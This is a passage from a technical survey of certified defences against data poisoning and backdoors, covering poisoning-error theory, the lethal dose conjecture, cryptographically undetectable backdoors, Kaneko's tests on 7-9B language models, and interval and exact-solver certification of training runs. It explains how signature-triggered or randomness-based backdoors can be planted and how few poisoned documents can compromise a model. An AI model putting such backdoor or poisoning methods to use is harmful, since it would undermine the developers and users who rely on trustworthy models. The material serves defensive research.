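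If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, the result reverses. Gao and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers with an example in three dimensions. The inputs lie on two parallel circles, the upper one labelled positive and the lower one negative. To attack a given point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A steeply tilted plane separates the new labels perfectly, so the poisoned data look like honest data from a different task. A learner accurate enough to pick up the short arc will learn the false labels, and more data only makes it more accurate. The attacker can do this for almost any input.

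*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* shows that when the attacker controls a fixed share η of the data, the best achievable error is V × η, up to a constant factor. V is the VC dimension of the class of rules, meaning the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the error is about 1%. This is consistent with the circles, where the attacker nearly always wins, because Gao and colleagues require a learner whose error on clean data falls to zero as the dataset grows. To withstand a constant share of poison, a learner has to accept some error on clean data, however large the dataset.

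Real data rarely have a perfect rule. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that without one, the unavoidable extra error is about √(V × η), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the same example, that is about 10% instead of 1%. Only a randomised learner can reach this rate, but it can do so even if the attacker sees its random choices. An attack can push a non-randomised learner's error to at least twice that of the best rule in the class, according to *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*.

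These formulas can't establish how much harm poisoned data could do to frontier models, because they cover the worst task that the class of rules allows, and ordinary text may be much easier to protect. A large network's VC dimension is at least roughly its number of parameters, which is 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A single poisoned document among 20 billion would therefore make V × η about 80, when an error rate can't exceed 1. Taken literally, this means one document is enough to defeat any learner on some conceivable task.

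The positive results also don't guarantee correct answers on inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. They cover most inputs from the clean distribution, where strange triggers almost never appear. Both papers treat backdoors as a separate problem because the attacker changes the input as well as the training data. For any input, with or without a trigger, a wide enough margin in the vote count still proves that a limited number of poisoned examples did not decide the answer. But the theorems don't guarantee a wide margin on triggered inputs.

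### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit based on how hard a particular input is to learn, rather than on the worst task in a class. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs k clean examples to get an input right, then no defence can tolerate more than N/k poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both add and remove examples.

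The intuition is that if one example in k is bad, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a bad one. Wang and colleagues support this with two theorems about telling data sources apart. Suppose two possible sources differ by 0.1% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), and the right answer to some question depends on which source is the true one. A learner needs at least on the order of 1,000 examples to tell them apart reliably. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing 0.1% of the examples on average. These theorems don't prove the conjecture in general, because 1,000 is only a minimum. If a learner needed a million examples, the conjecture would imply that an attacker could succeed by changing far less than 0.1% of them, which the theorems don't establish.

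Wang and colleagues verify the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match each group to its label. In the second, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them. In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points. A later paper, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), counts only the first two as rigorously proven. In the Gaussian setting, Wang and colleagues' result on clean data is a minimum number of examples, which leaves the same gap as before. In every setting, they also exclude learners that ignore the training labels.

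If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer could divide the data into N/k parts of k examples, train an accurate model on each, and tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/k. Learning from fewer examples would then directly improve security. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding altered copies of the training images, which let models for the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs reach the same accuracy with half the data. The ensemble could then provably tolerate roughly twice as much poisoning. For a set of traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the amount of poisoning the ensemble could provably tolerate more than tripled. These results fit the conjecture, but they don't rule out a better defence.

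The conjecture treats each test input separately, which suits targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that the conjecture may overstate the danger of indiscriminate attacks, because one set of poisoned examples may not be able to harm many inputs at once.

#### Growing tolerance and near-constant attacks

A tolerance of N/k grows with the dataset, while Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough whatever its size. The two are compatible because the conjecture gives an upper bound for the best possible defence, while the experiments used ordinary training, where one model learns from all the data and nothing limits the influence of a few hundred documents. Ordinary training falls far short of the bound, so it doesn't become more robust as the bound rises.

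The trigger may also make k very large. In the memorisation setting, an input's protection depends on how many times it appears in the clean data with the right label, and a trigger may never appear there. Applying this to language models is an interpretation, since they generalise from one text to another, but it fits the earlier explanation of why clean data does little against triggers.

Using the growing tolerance would require splitting the data among many models. To withstand 250 corrupted votes, an ensemble needs at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the corruption. Dividing DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens among 501 models gives each about 66 billion, a quarter of what Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model read. Each model could be much weaker than one trained on the whole corpus. Theory therefore permits a certificate for 250 documents at this scale, but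 the known method loses much of the benefit of having so much data.

### Undetectable backdoors

Developers could avoid this cost if they could inspect a finished model and find any backdoor in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows that this is computationally infeasible in some cases. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it.

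One construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. The company adds a mechanism that overrides the usual decision if the low-order digits of an application contain a valid signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so a bank that can only run the model will never find an input on which it differs from the honest version. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one. This guarantee covers only people who test the model from outside. The backdoor can survive further training, so the bank can't count on a few more steps of gradient descent to remove it.

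Another construction withstands full inspection, but only for simpler models. It works for random Fourier features, a method that draws random features at the start and then learns how to weight them, and a similar version works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The company trains honestly on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from a clean model, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this extends to other popular training methods, so the result is not a theorem about frontier models.

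These backdoors also limit formal verification of finished models. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that small changes to the input could never fool, and suppose someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method. A sound verifier would have to reject the backdoored classifiers, since every input to them has a nearby version that causes an error. If the verifier were also fast, it would have to reject almost all the clean classifiers too, because otherwise it could detect the backdoor. NP-hardness only guarantees that some difficult cases exist, whereas here nearly every model from the training method would be difficult to verify.

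This is a reason to verify training instead of relying on the finished model. But a certificate against data poisoning wouldn't catch the dishonest company, because its dataset is clean. Such a certificate assumes that the training program and initial parameters are sound, and the company has corrupted these. The bank would need proof that the declared training took place. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this proof must also cover the random numbers, which could, for instance, be supplied by the bank or generated jointly by several servers, at least one of them honest. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also help only if the company provided just the computing power. If the company designed the training method too, the bank could verify that the company had followed the design but still not know whether the design was safe.

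An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such backdoors to be detectable in general, because earlier work found statistical traces of them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples. The model can acquire such a backdoor only by learning, from those examples, the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the model had can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule.

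Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When it depended on a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance. The proof doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key, and it applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to detecting that one exists. A defender who has never seen the backdoor fire has no labelled examples from which to reconstruct the rule.

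## Certified training runs with interval bounds

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) bounds how far an attacker could have moved each parameter, using the actual network and data instead of a general smoothness constant. Sosnin and colleagues have used its simplest version to certify small networks, in most cases over no more than about 200 training steps. The method takes fairly little compute, but its bounds loosen too quickly to certify the full training of a frontier model.

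### How AGT works

AGT encloses the reachable set, meaning all the parameter values that training could produce from any dataset within the budget. The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a box of zero width, because the developer knows the initial parameters exactly.
2. For each example in the batch, find limits on its gradient that hold for every setting of the parameters inside the current box.
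3. For each parameter, work out the highest and lowest average gradient that an attacker could cause by tampering with n examples in the batch.
4. Update the box with these two extremes and move on to the next batch.

With α for the learning rate, the update is:

new lower limit = old lower limit − α × highest average gradient

new upper limit = old upper limit − α × lowest average gradient

If the old box contains every parameter setting the attacker could have caused so far, the new box does too. The first box contains the only possible starting point, so the last box contains every possible trained model.

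The gradient limits in step 2 come from interval arithmetic, which works with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.4 and 1.2. AGT carries such ranges forward through the network to get a range for the output, then backward to get a range for each gradient. When the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, the gradient range has to cover both the unit being on and the unit being off, which can make it much wider.

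Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, an existing method that bounds a network's output using linear functions, which preserve some of the relationship between a unit's input and output. CROWN's bounds tend to be tighter for deep networks, while plain intervals can be tighter for shallow ones, so the researchers compute both and keep the tighter bounds. They use plain intervals for the backward pass.

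After training, AGT runs the input through the network with every parameter ranging over the final box. If the spam filter's score for the fraudulent invoice always stays above 0.5, AGT certifies the decision as stable. With several classes, the lowest possible score for the predicted class must be at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class. To certify against a backdoor, AGT also lets the input range over every version that the trigger could produce.

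### Why arbitrary substitution requires clipping

Step 3 depends on the threat model. If the attacker can only delete examples, the highest average comes from removing the n examples with the lowest gradients. If the attacker can change examples by a limited amount, AGT calculates how much each change could raise the gradient and adds the n largest increases. In both cases the possible gradients have finite limits.

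An attacker who can substitute anything could write an example with an arbitrarily large gradient, so without clipping the box would have no finite width. AGT therefore clips each component of every example's gradient to between −κ and κ, whereas the clipping in the theorems above limits the length of the whole gradient. The certificate applies to the real model only if the developer trains it with the same clipping as AGT.

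Suppose one parameter of the spam filter starts at exactly 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and κ is 1. The first batch has five emails, whose gradients for this parameter are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The attacker can replace one of them.

| Case | Average gradient | Parameter after the step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.30 | 1.970 |
| Replace the 0.1 with 1 | 0.48 | 1.952 |
| Replace the 0.7 with −1 | −0.04 | 2.004 |

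The new box runs from 1.952 to 2.004. At the next step, AGT needs gradient limits that hold for every value in this range, so even an untouched email now has a range of possible gradients.

Replacing n examples in a batch of b adds at least 2αnκ/b to the width of every parameter's range. A smaller κ reduces this amount, but clipping too much removes useful information from clean examples. Sosnin and colleagues write that increasing κ raised certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy in one experiment. The formula suggests the opposite trade-off, so they may have meant "decreasing".

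### How the box grows without an attacker

The box can become very wide even when the model is hardly sensitive to poisoning. For example, a model with one parameter, θ, and the loss θ²/2 has gradient θ, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step takes θ to θ − 0.1θ, or 0.9θ. Suppose an attack on the first batch has left θ between 0.9 and 1.1, and the attacker does nothing more.

The true range after the next step is 0.81 to 0.99, but interval arithmetic gives a wider one because it treats θ and its gradient as independent. For the lower limit, it takes the smallest θ and subtracts a step based on the largest gradient, which gives 0.9 − 0.11 = 0.79. For the upper limit, it does the reverse and gets 1.1 − 0.09 = 1.01. No real run can reach either limit, because the gradient in this example always equals θ.

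| Steps | True width of the range | Width computed with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 2,756 |

After 100 steps, training has almost erased the attack's effect, but the computed range runs from about −1,378 to 1,378. The loss is strongly convex, so the error-growth theorem gives a gap that shrinks. Interval arithmetic instead multiplies the range's width by 1.1 at every step, the same factor the theorem gives for a loss that is only smooth.

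Each update increases the width of an AGT box by α times the difference between the highest and lowest average gradients. Because this difference can't be negative, the box can never shrink, even when the real runs are converging on the same parameters.

In this example, simplifying θ − 0.1θ to 0.9θ before using intervals removes the looseness. But in a neural network, each gradient depends on many parameters in a complicated way, and tracking that dependence requires more elaborate shapes than boxes.

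### Other sources of looseness

AGT also computes the worst case for each parameter separately. Suppose changing one email could push the first parameter up and changing a different email could push the second one up. An attacker who can change only one email can't do both, but the box includes points where both parameters are pushed up. In a network with thousands of parameters, the corners of the box combine thousands of these separate worst cases, and no actual attack could reach them.

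The attacker's budget causes a similar problem. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker tamper with n examples in every batch, because tracking the remaining budget would be harder. But the certificate covers only n tampered examples in the whole dataset, since the attacker might put them all in one batch. With n = 100 and 200 batches, the box allows for 20,000 tampered examples, while the certificate covers 100.

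They suggest a way to recover some of this if the attacker doesn't know the data order and the poison is spread randomly. Suppose 250 poisoned documents fall at random into the roughly 350,000 batches of DeepSeek's pretraining run. The chance that any batch gets three or more is about 1 in 50,000, so allowing for two per batch would nearly always be enough. The certificate would hold with high probability rather than with certainty. But the box would still allow for two poisoned documents in every batch, or 700,000 in total.

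The bounds loosen roughly exponentially with network depth, because each layer's ranges feed into the next. They also loosen when there are many classes. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with softmax and train with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on those probabilities. AGT bounds each probability separately, without using the constraint that they must sum to 1.

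For example, suppose every class's score could lie anywhere in the same range of width 5. The upper limits on the probabilities then add up to about 2 with two classes, 9.4 with ten, and 148 with 100,000. A language model would be a particularly bad case, because it predicts the next token from a vocabulary of roughly that last size.

AGT also loses precision when it reports accuracy over a test set. It finds the worst outcome for each input separately and then combines them, although there may be no single poisoned dataset that could cause all those errors. The resulting accuracy is a valid lower bound, but the true worst-case accuracy may be higher.

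### What the certified runs achieved

Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT with boxes on four main poisoning problems. The parameter and step counts in the table follow from the stated network sizes, dataset sizes and batch sizes.

| Task | Trained part of the model | Training steps | Tampering considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 units, about 650 parameters | About 200 at the default batch size, up to about 20,000 with the smallest batches | Small changes to inputs or labels |
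| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | Dense part of a small image network | At most about 33 | Changes to scans, labels or both |
| Steering (PilotNet) | Dense layers only | At most 8 | Small changes to steering labels |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Linear model, about 330 parameters | 3 | Wrong labels |

#### Household electricity

In the electricity experiment, the model predicted a number and AGT bounded its average squared error on test data. The bounds were still informative when the attacker could change all 10,000 readings in every batch, though each only slightly. A guarantee against Phantom Transfer would need to allow for changes this widespread, but the limit on the size of each change has no obvious equivalent for text.

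The researchers then held the attack at 100 readings per batch, each moved by at most 0.01, and varied the training setup. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster but also made the bounds loosen faster. Larger batches gave tighter bounds. The researchers attribute this to the 100 poisoned readings having less weight in each average. Setting the attack limit per batch probably contributes too. In one pass over the data, batches ten times larger mean a tenth as many steps, so the attacker can poison only a tenth as many readings in total.

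Sosnin and colleagues also attacked this model to see how close real poisoning came to the bounds. They chose poisoned readings that pushed selected parameters as far as possible in a given direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean run, while the boxes covered a much larger area. In another attack, they repeated one reading with random labels to try to stop the model from learning it, and the results again stayed well inside the bounds. The gap may come from loose bounds, weak attacks or both.

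#### Retinal scans

In the retinal experiment, a network classified scans as normal or abnormal. The researchers first trained it to be less sensitive to small changes in its input, leaving out scans that showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They then fine-tuned its dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen, and assumed that an attacker might have tampered with the drusen scans.

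A developer who distrusts the new data can always keep the original model, so that model's accuracy is a useful minimum standard. When the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above this standard until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the batch's drusen scans. When the attacker could change only images, the certified accuracy fell below the standard at about 500 scans, each altered by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could make arbitrary substitutions. In a separate test, random mislabelling substantially reduced the model's accuracy, but not below the certified limit.

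A budget of 600 is within the range that attacks on fine-tuned language models have needed. But it applies to the labels of one yes-or-no question, in a network whose earlier layers have fixed parameters, so those layers' part of the box has zero width.

Much of the weakness in the backdoor results came from bounding how the finished network responds to altered images, not from bounding training. Even with clean training data, allowing a trigger to change each pixel by 0.009 brought the certified accuracy below 50%. A tighter verifier for the finished network could improve these results without changing the training bounds.

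#### Steering

PilotNet predicts a steering angle from an image of the road. The researchers trained it on five driving videos and fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth, which had difficult lighting. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the sixth video. The certified error grew as the attacker altered more labels (up to 300 in the illustrated example), and the growth depended strongly on how far the attacker could move each label.

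#### Label changes and input changes

In classification, each wrong label loosens the certified bounds much more than a slightly altered input does. On a simple set of two-dimensional points, Sosnin and colleagues got bounds of about the same width for five wrong labels as for 200 altered inputs. This is because a wrong label changes from 0 to 1, while an altered input moves only a short distance. In regression, where labels can also change by small amounts, altered inputs loosen the bounds more than altered labels do because they affect both the forward and the backward pass.

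### Comparison with partition aggregation

MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, allows a direct comparison with partition aggregation. Sosnin and colleagues considered an attacker who can change only the labels. Because they assumed the images were clean, they could safely compress each image to 32 numbers before training. They then trained a linear model for three steps, each using the whole dataset.

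Partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees than AGT at every number of wrong labels tested, even though AGT had a simpler problem to solve, a linear model trained very briefly. AGT did better than randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to the training labels, but only when there were few wrong labels. The figures for both other methods came from earlier papers, so the models and training setups differed.

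AGT took a few seconds, while partition aggregation took about 20 hours to train 3,000 models. AGT also analyzes a single model, so a developer doesn't have to replace it with an ensemble. The model is trained in the usual way, except when substitution requires clipping. But partition aggregation was the better choice in these experiments for someone who mainly wants the largest certified budget.

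### What prevents AGT from scaling

A frontier model could be too large for AGT because AGT would need too much compute or memory, or because its bounds would be too loose. Based on the published timings, the compute needed for plain intervals seems manageable.

| Experiment | Seconds per step with AGT | Seconds per step without AGT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
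| MNIST | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

Sosnin and colleagues say that certified training typically takes less than twice as much computation as normal training, but only two of the four runs did. In theory, plain intervals take at most about four times as much, which would make a frontier run very expensive but not impossible. CROWN would take far more for a large network, because its extra computation grows with the number of layers times the number of units per layer. For a network with 100 layers of 10,000 units, that product is 1 million.

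Memory looks manageable too. The box needs only two extra numbers for each parameter. Choosing the worst n examples for each parameter takes more memory, because AGT has to store the most extreme gradients in the batch. With a budget of 250, that means 250 high and 250 low values for each parameter, or 800 trillion numbers for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid this by assuming that every replaced example had the most extreme gradient that clipping allows, and keeping only a running total. The bounds would be somewhat looser but still sound.

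Loose bounds are the main obstacle. In the one-parameter example, they became useless after 100 steps, and greater width and depth make them looser. Sosnin and colleagues say that informative guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. DeepSeek already uses very large batches, but its pretraining still took at least about 350,000 steps, compared with about 200 in the electricity experiment at its default batch size. The electricity runs with the smallest batches took up to about 20,000 steps, but smaller batches also gave looser bounds. More computing power would let a developer finish the calculation, but it would not tighten the bounds.

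Briefly fine-tuning a few layers avoids much of the problem, and it is also how AGT has come closest to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In their 2026 AGT paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Sosnin and colleagues used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to turn each of 40,000 film reviews into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a network with 100 hidden units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and used AGT to bound the effect of replacing reviews.

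The experiment aimed to protect the reviewers' privacy by adding a suitable amount of noise to the model's answers, so it doesn't give a certified accuracy under poisoning. GPT-2's own parameters also stayed fixed, so AGT didn't have to bound the training of a transformer. That would require carrying ranges through the transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens and normally use a softmax. Sosnin and colleagues note that linear bounds on softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than assuming that each probability lies between 0 and 1.

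## Exact solvers and tighter enclosures

An exact solver can remove nearly all the looseness in AGT's boxes, but researchers have achieved this only for very small models and short training runs. An exact description of a frontier run would have around 10¹⁷ unknowns for the parameters alone. Other shapes might be tighter than boxes and need less computation than exact solving, but experiments so far give little evidence of how they would perform on large networks.

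### Training as an optimization problem

AGT with boxes goes through training one operation at a time and widens its ranges as it goes. The alternative is to write the whole run as a list of equations and have a solver find the worst outcome that satisfies all of them. In their journal paper on AGT, Sosnin and colleagues build the equations from these parts:

- **Parameters at every step.** Each parameter has a separate variable for its value after each step, and the gradient update links one step's values to the next.
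- **Yes-or-no choices.** In the spam filter, one variable per email would record whether the attacker tampered with it, and at most five of these could be "yes". Further variables record whether each ReLU unit is on for each email in a batch.
- **Products of unknowns.** Each layer multiplies its weights by activations, the outputs of the layer before. In a finished network the weights are known numbers. During training, the attacker can influence both the weights and the activations, so the solver has to multiply one unknown by another.

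This is called a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. The researchers solve it with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program that uses branch and bound. For example, Gurobi might consider the case where email 17 is poisoned and calculate an upper limit on the damage. If it has already found an attack without email 17 that does more damage than that limit, it can skip every combination that includes the email. This often saves a lot of computation, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

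The solver gains precision by tracking how quantities depend on each other. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 2. One ReLU unit receives a + b, another receives a − b, and the network subtracts the first unit's output from the second's. Interval bounds put the first output between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, and therefore the result between −4 and 2. But a − b cannot exceed a + b, because b is never negative, so the true maximum is 0, which the solver finds.

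Not every training run fits this form. The equations can exactly express squared error and hinge loss (which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a safe margin), but a solver would have to approximate cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

### Relaxations and rolling horizons

A relaxation makes the problem easier by allowing some impossible outcomes. The answer remains sound because all the possible outcomes are still included. Sosnin and colleagues use two relaxations. One lets yes-or-no variables take values in between, so the attacker could half-poison ten emails instead of fully poisoning five. The other replaces each product with a range set by linear limits. For example, if two unknowns lie between 0 and 1 and both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the relaxed version allows anything from 0 to 0.5.

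A rolling horizon divides training into windows of a few steps. The solver handles the first window as a single problem, puts a box around the parameters at the end, and starts the next window from that box. Each problem is smaller, but the box discards information about how the parameters depend on each other. The attacker can also choose different examples to poison in each window.

### The half-moons experiment

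Sosnin and colleagues compared these options on half-moons, a synthetic dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a 10-parameter classifier on 128 points for 14 batches and let the attacker flip one label. To measure looseness, they summed the widths of the final ranges for all 10 parameters. Plain intervals gave a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds. The table gives the solver's widths, with running times in brackets.

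| Steps per window | Both relaxed | Only yes-or-no choices relaxed | Only products relaxed | Nothing relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66 s) | 296.4 (4,418 s) | 207.5 (355 s) | 198.5 (290 s) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60 s) | 244.8 (28,954 s) | 78.2 (37,849 s) | 79.0 (54,192 s) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86 s) | 233.5 (30,689 s) | 55.8 (58,724 s) | 52.2 (54,634 s) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105 s) | 220.7 (25,170 s) | 65.5 (66,705 s) | 65.1 (67,847 s) |
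| 14 (full run) | 207.7 (157 s) | 201.9 (33,157 s) | 16.6 (9,020 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Solving the exact formulation over the full run took 54 minutes and gave a box of width 15.3. The researchers retrained with every possible label flip and found that some flip reached each end of each parameter's range. No box could therefore be narrower, so the interval box was 22 times wider than necessary after only 14 steps.

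Most of the improvement came from keeping the yes-or-no choices exact. Over the full run, relaxing the choices made the width 13 times larger, while relaxing the products made almost no difference. This is a problem for larger cases, because the choices can also make the number of combinations grow very quickly.

Windows of seven steps gave looser results than windows of five, although longer windows should be tighter. The likely reason is that the solver has a limit of one hour per problem, after which it returns the best bound it has. The full run was much faster to solve than most of the shorter windows, probably because it starts from known parameters, so the choice of which label to flip determines the rest of the run. A later window starts from a box of possible parameters, and the solver has to search over those too.

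For a single flipped label, retraining the model on every possible dataset is quicker than using an exact solver. There are only 128 possible flips, and retraining such a small model 128 times would almost certainly take less than 54 minutes. A solver is more useful when the attacker can change inputs by any amount within a range, because there are then too many possible datasets to retrain on each one.

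### MIBP-Cert: exact steps with boxes between them

MIBP-Cert solves each training step exactly, then puts a box around the possible parameters before the next step. For every parameter, it solves one optimization problem to find the lowest possible new value and another to find the highest. The box can therefore shrink when training pulls the possible parameters together, whereas a box computed with interval arithmetic can't.

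Lorenz and colleagues tested it on a version of half-moons with 100 training points, using a 102-parameter network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Training typically took 5 to 10 steps, each on 100 points. The attacker could move every training point by a small amount. The table compares the method's certified accuracy with that of AGT and FullCert, an earlier interval method by the same three researchers.

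| Largest change to each input | FullCert | AGT | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

The extra precision made no difference for tiny changes but added about 10 percentage points for the largest. Lorenz and colleagues also report that their results varied much less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06%, compared with up to 11.2% for FullCert. The 0.06% figure is hard to believe, because with 200 test points, a single point changes the result by 0.5 percentage points. It may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage, in which case the standard deviation is up to about 6 percentage points and the advantage in stability is much smaller.

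MIBP-Cert also did better than FullCert on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient and 369 training examples. When each standardized measurement could change by up to 0.001, MIBP-Cert certified 94% accuracy and FullCert certified 83%. With changes of up to 0.01, the figures were 51% and 38%.

The equations can also describe errors that don't fit a simple distance limit. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 people over 50 to predict how often someone visits the doctor. To test the effect of people overstating their mental health, they let each mental health answer in the training data be either what the person reported or one level worse. MIBP-Cert certified that 91.5% of the test predictions would stay the same. It certified only 50.7% as correct, but the model's accuracy was just 56.3% even if every answer was accurate.

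This precision takes much longer to compute. On half-moons with the smallest changes, MIBP-Cert took 19 seconds per pass over the data, while the interval methods took 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. Lorenz and colleagues write that running time corresponds roughly to the number of parameters, but the times they measured grow faster than the parameter count.

| Units in the hidden layer | Parameters | Seconds for the first pass |
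|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 52 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 102 | 4.79 |
| 30 | 152 | 27.7 |

The largest of these networks has less than six times as many parameters as the smallest but takes 37 times as long. A stronger attacker also makes the search harder. With batches of 100, Gurobi explored 116 branches in the first two steps when the attacker could change inputs by 0.01, and 174,552 when the attacker could change them by 0.1.

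Solving each step exactly also doesn't remove the looseness from the boxes between steps. In Sosnin and colleagues' half-moons experiment, the closest equivalent is the one-step window with nothing relaxed. It gives a width of 198.5, which is much narrower than the interval result but still 13 times the true width. Lorenz and colleagues argue that their bounds should remain stable over longer training, and they saw no divergence in practice, but their argument assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

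### Exact certification of a whole run

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker's choices, every training step and the model's performance on the test data into a single optimization problem, without using any boxes. The solver searches directly for the attack that causes, for example, the most test errors. The exact formulation in the AGT paper still ended with a box around the final parameters, which left a small gap between the decisions it could certify and those that were actually safe.

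They describe the method as the first that is both sound and complete for poisoning attacks on gradient-based training. As it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found and a limit that it has proved no attack can exceed. Suppose that on 40 test points the worst known attack causes 9 errors and the proven limit is 12. The developer can already certify at least 28 correct answers, which is sound but may be pessimistic. If the two figures meet at 10, the developer knows that the exact worst case is 30 correct answers and has the attack that causes it.

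Completeness therefore depends on the solver finishing. It also applies only to one initialization and one data order, the same condition that AGT has.

All the experiments used a single linear layer, with a time limit of one hour:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 20 | Tell two species of flower apart |
| Half-moons | 100 | 40 | Tell two crescents apart |
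| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | Predict how far the disease has progressed |

On half-moons, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. With six or more it ran out of time, though its upper bound on the damage was still valid. The researchers also search for attacks by retraining the model on many candidates. For up to about four flips, this search can try every combination and find the exact worst case, so the solver handled roughly one more flip than brute force.

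The solver was more useful on the diabetes data, where brute force isn't possible because the attacker could change 50 labels by any amount up to 0.5 each. The attacker's aim was to stop the model from learning. The solver found the best possible attack, which made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

In all these settings, existing incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has a lot of weight. The comparison shows that a 0% certificate can come entirely from loose bounds, but it doesn't show how those methods would compare on the larger datasets they were designed for.

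### How the problem grows

The AGT paper gives formulas for the size of the exact problem. The problem has one variable for each parameter at each step, a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit on each example in every batch, and another yes-or-no variable for each example that the attacker might poison.

The table applies these formulas to the half-moons experiment and to an illustrative frontier run. The frontier run has 1 trillion parameters, 100,000 steps and 100 million tokens per batch. We assume that each token passes through 1 million units that can be on or off, and that documents average 1,000 tokens. The half-moons model has no ReLU units, but its hinge loss needs one on-or-off variable per example per step.

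| Variables | Half-moons | Illustrative frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | 10 × 14 = 140 | 10¹² × 10⁵ = 10¹⁷ |
| On-or-off choices | 64 × 14 = 896 | 10⁶ × 10¹³ = 10¹⁹ |
| Choices of poisoned examples | 128 | 10¹⁰ |

Storing one value for each parameter variable, at eight bytes each, would take 800 petabytes. Ordinary training also computes 10¹⁷ parameter values, but it can discard each step's values after computing the next step's. A solver has to treat all 10¹⁷ values as unknowns and search for a combination that satisfies every equation.

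Relaxing the products makes the problem even larger, because each weight needs a separate variable for every example it is multiplied with. This raises the number of variables for half-moons from 140 to about 9,000. The frontier run would need 10²⁵, counting every token as an example.

These figures make it implausible that anyone could solve a frontier run exactly by writing it out this way, but they don't rule out smaller proofs about such a run. The attacker's choice of data determines every other variable, and a proof that made better use of this might avoid most of the unknowns.

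### Other ways to tighten the enclosure

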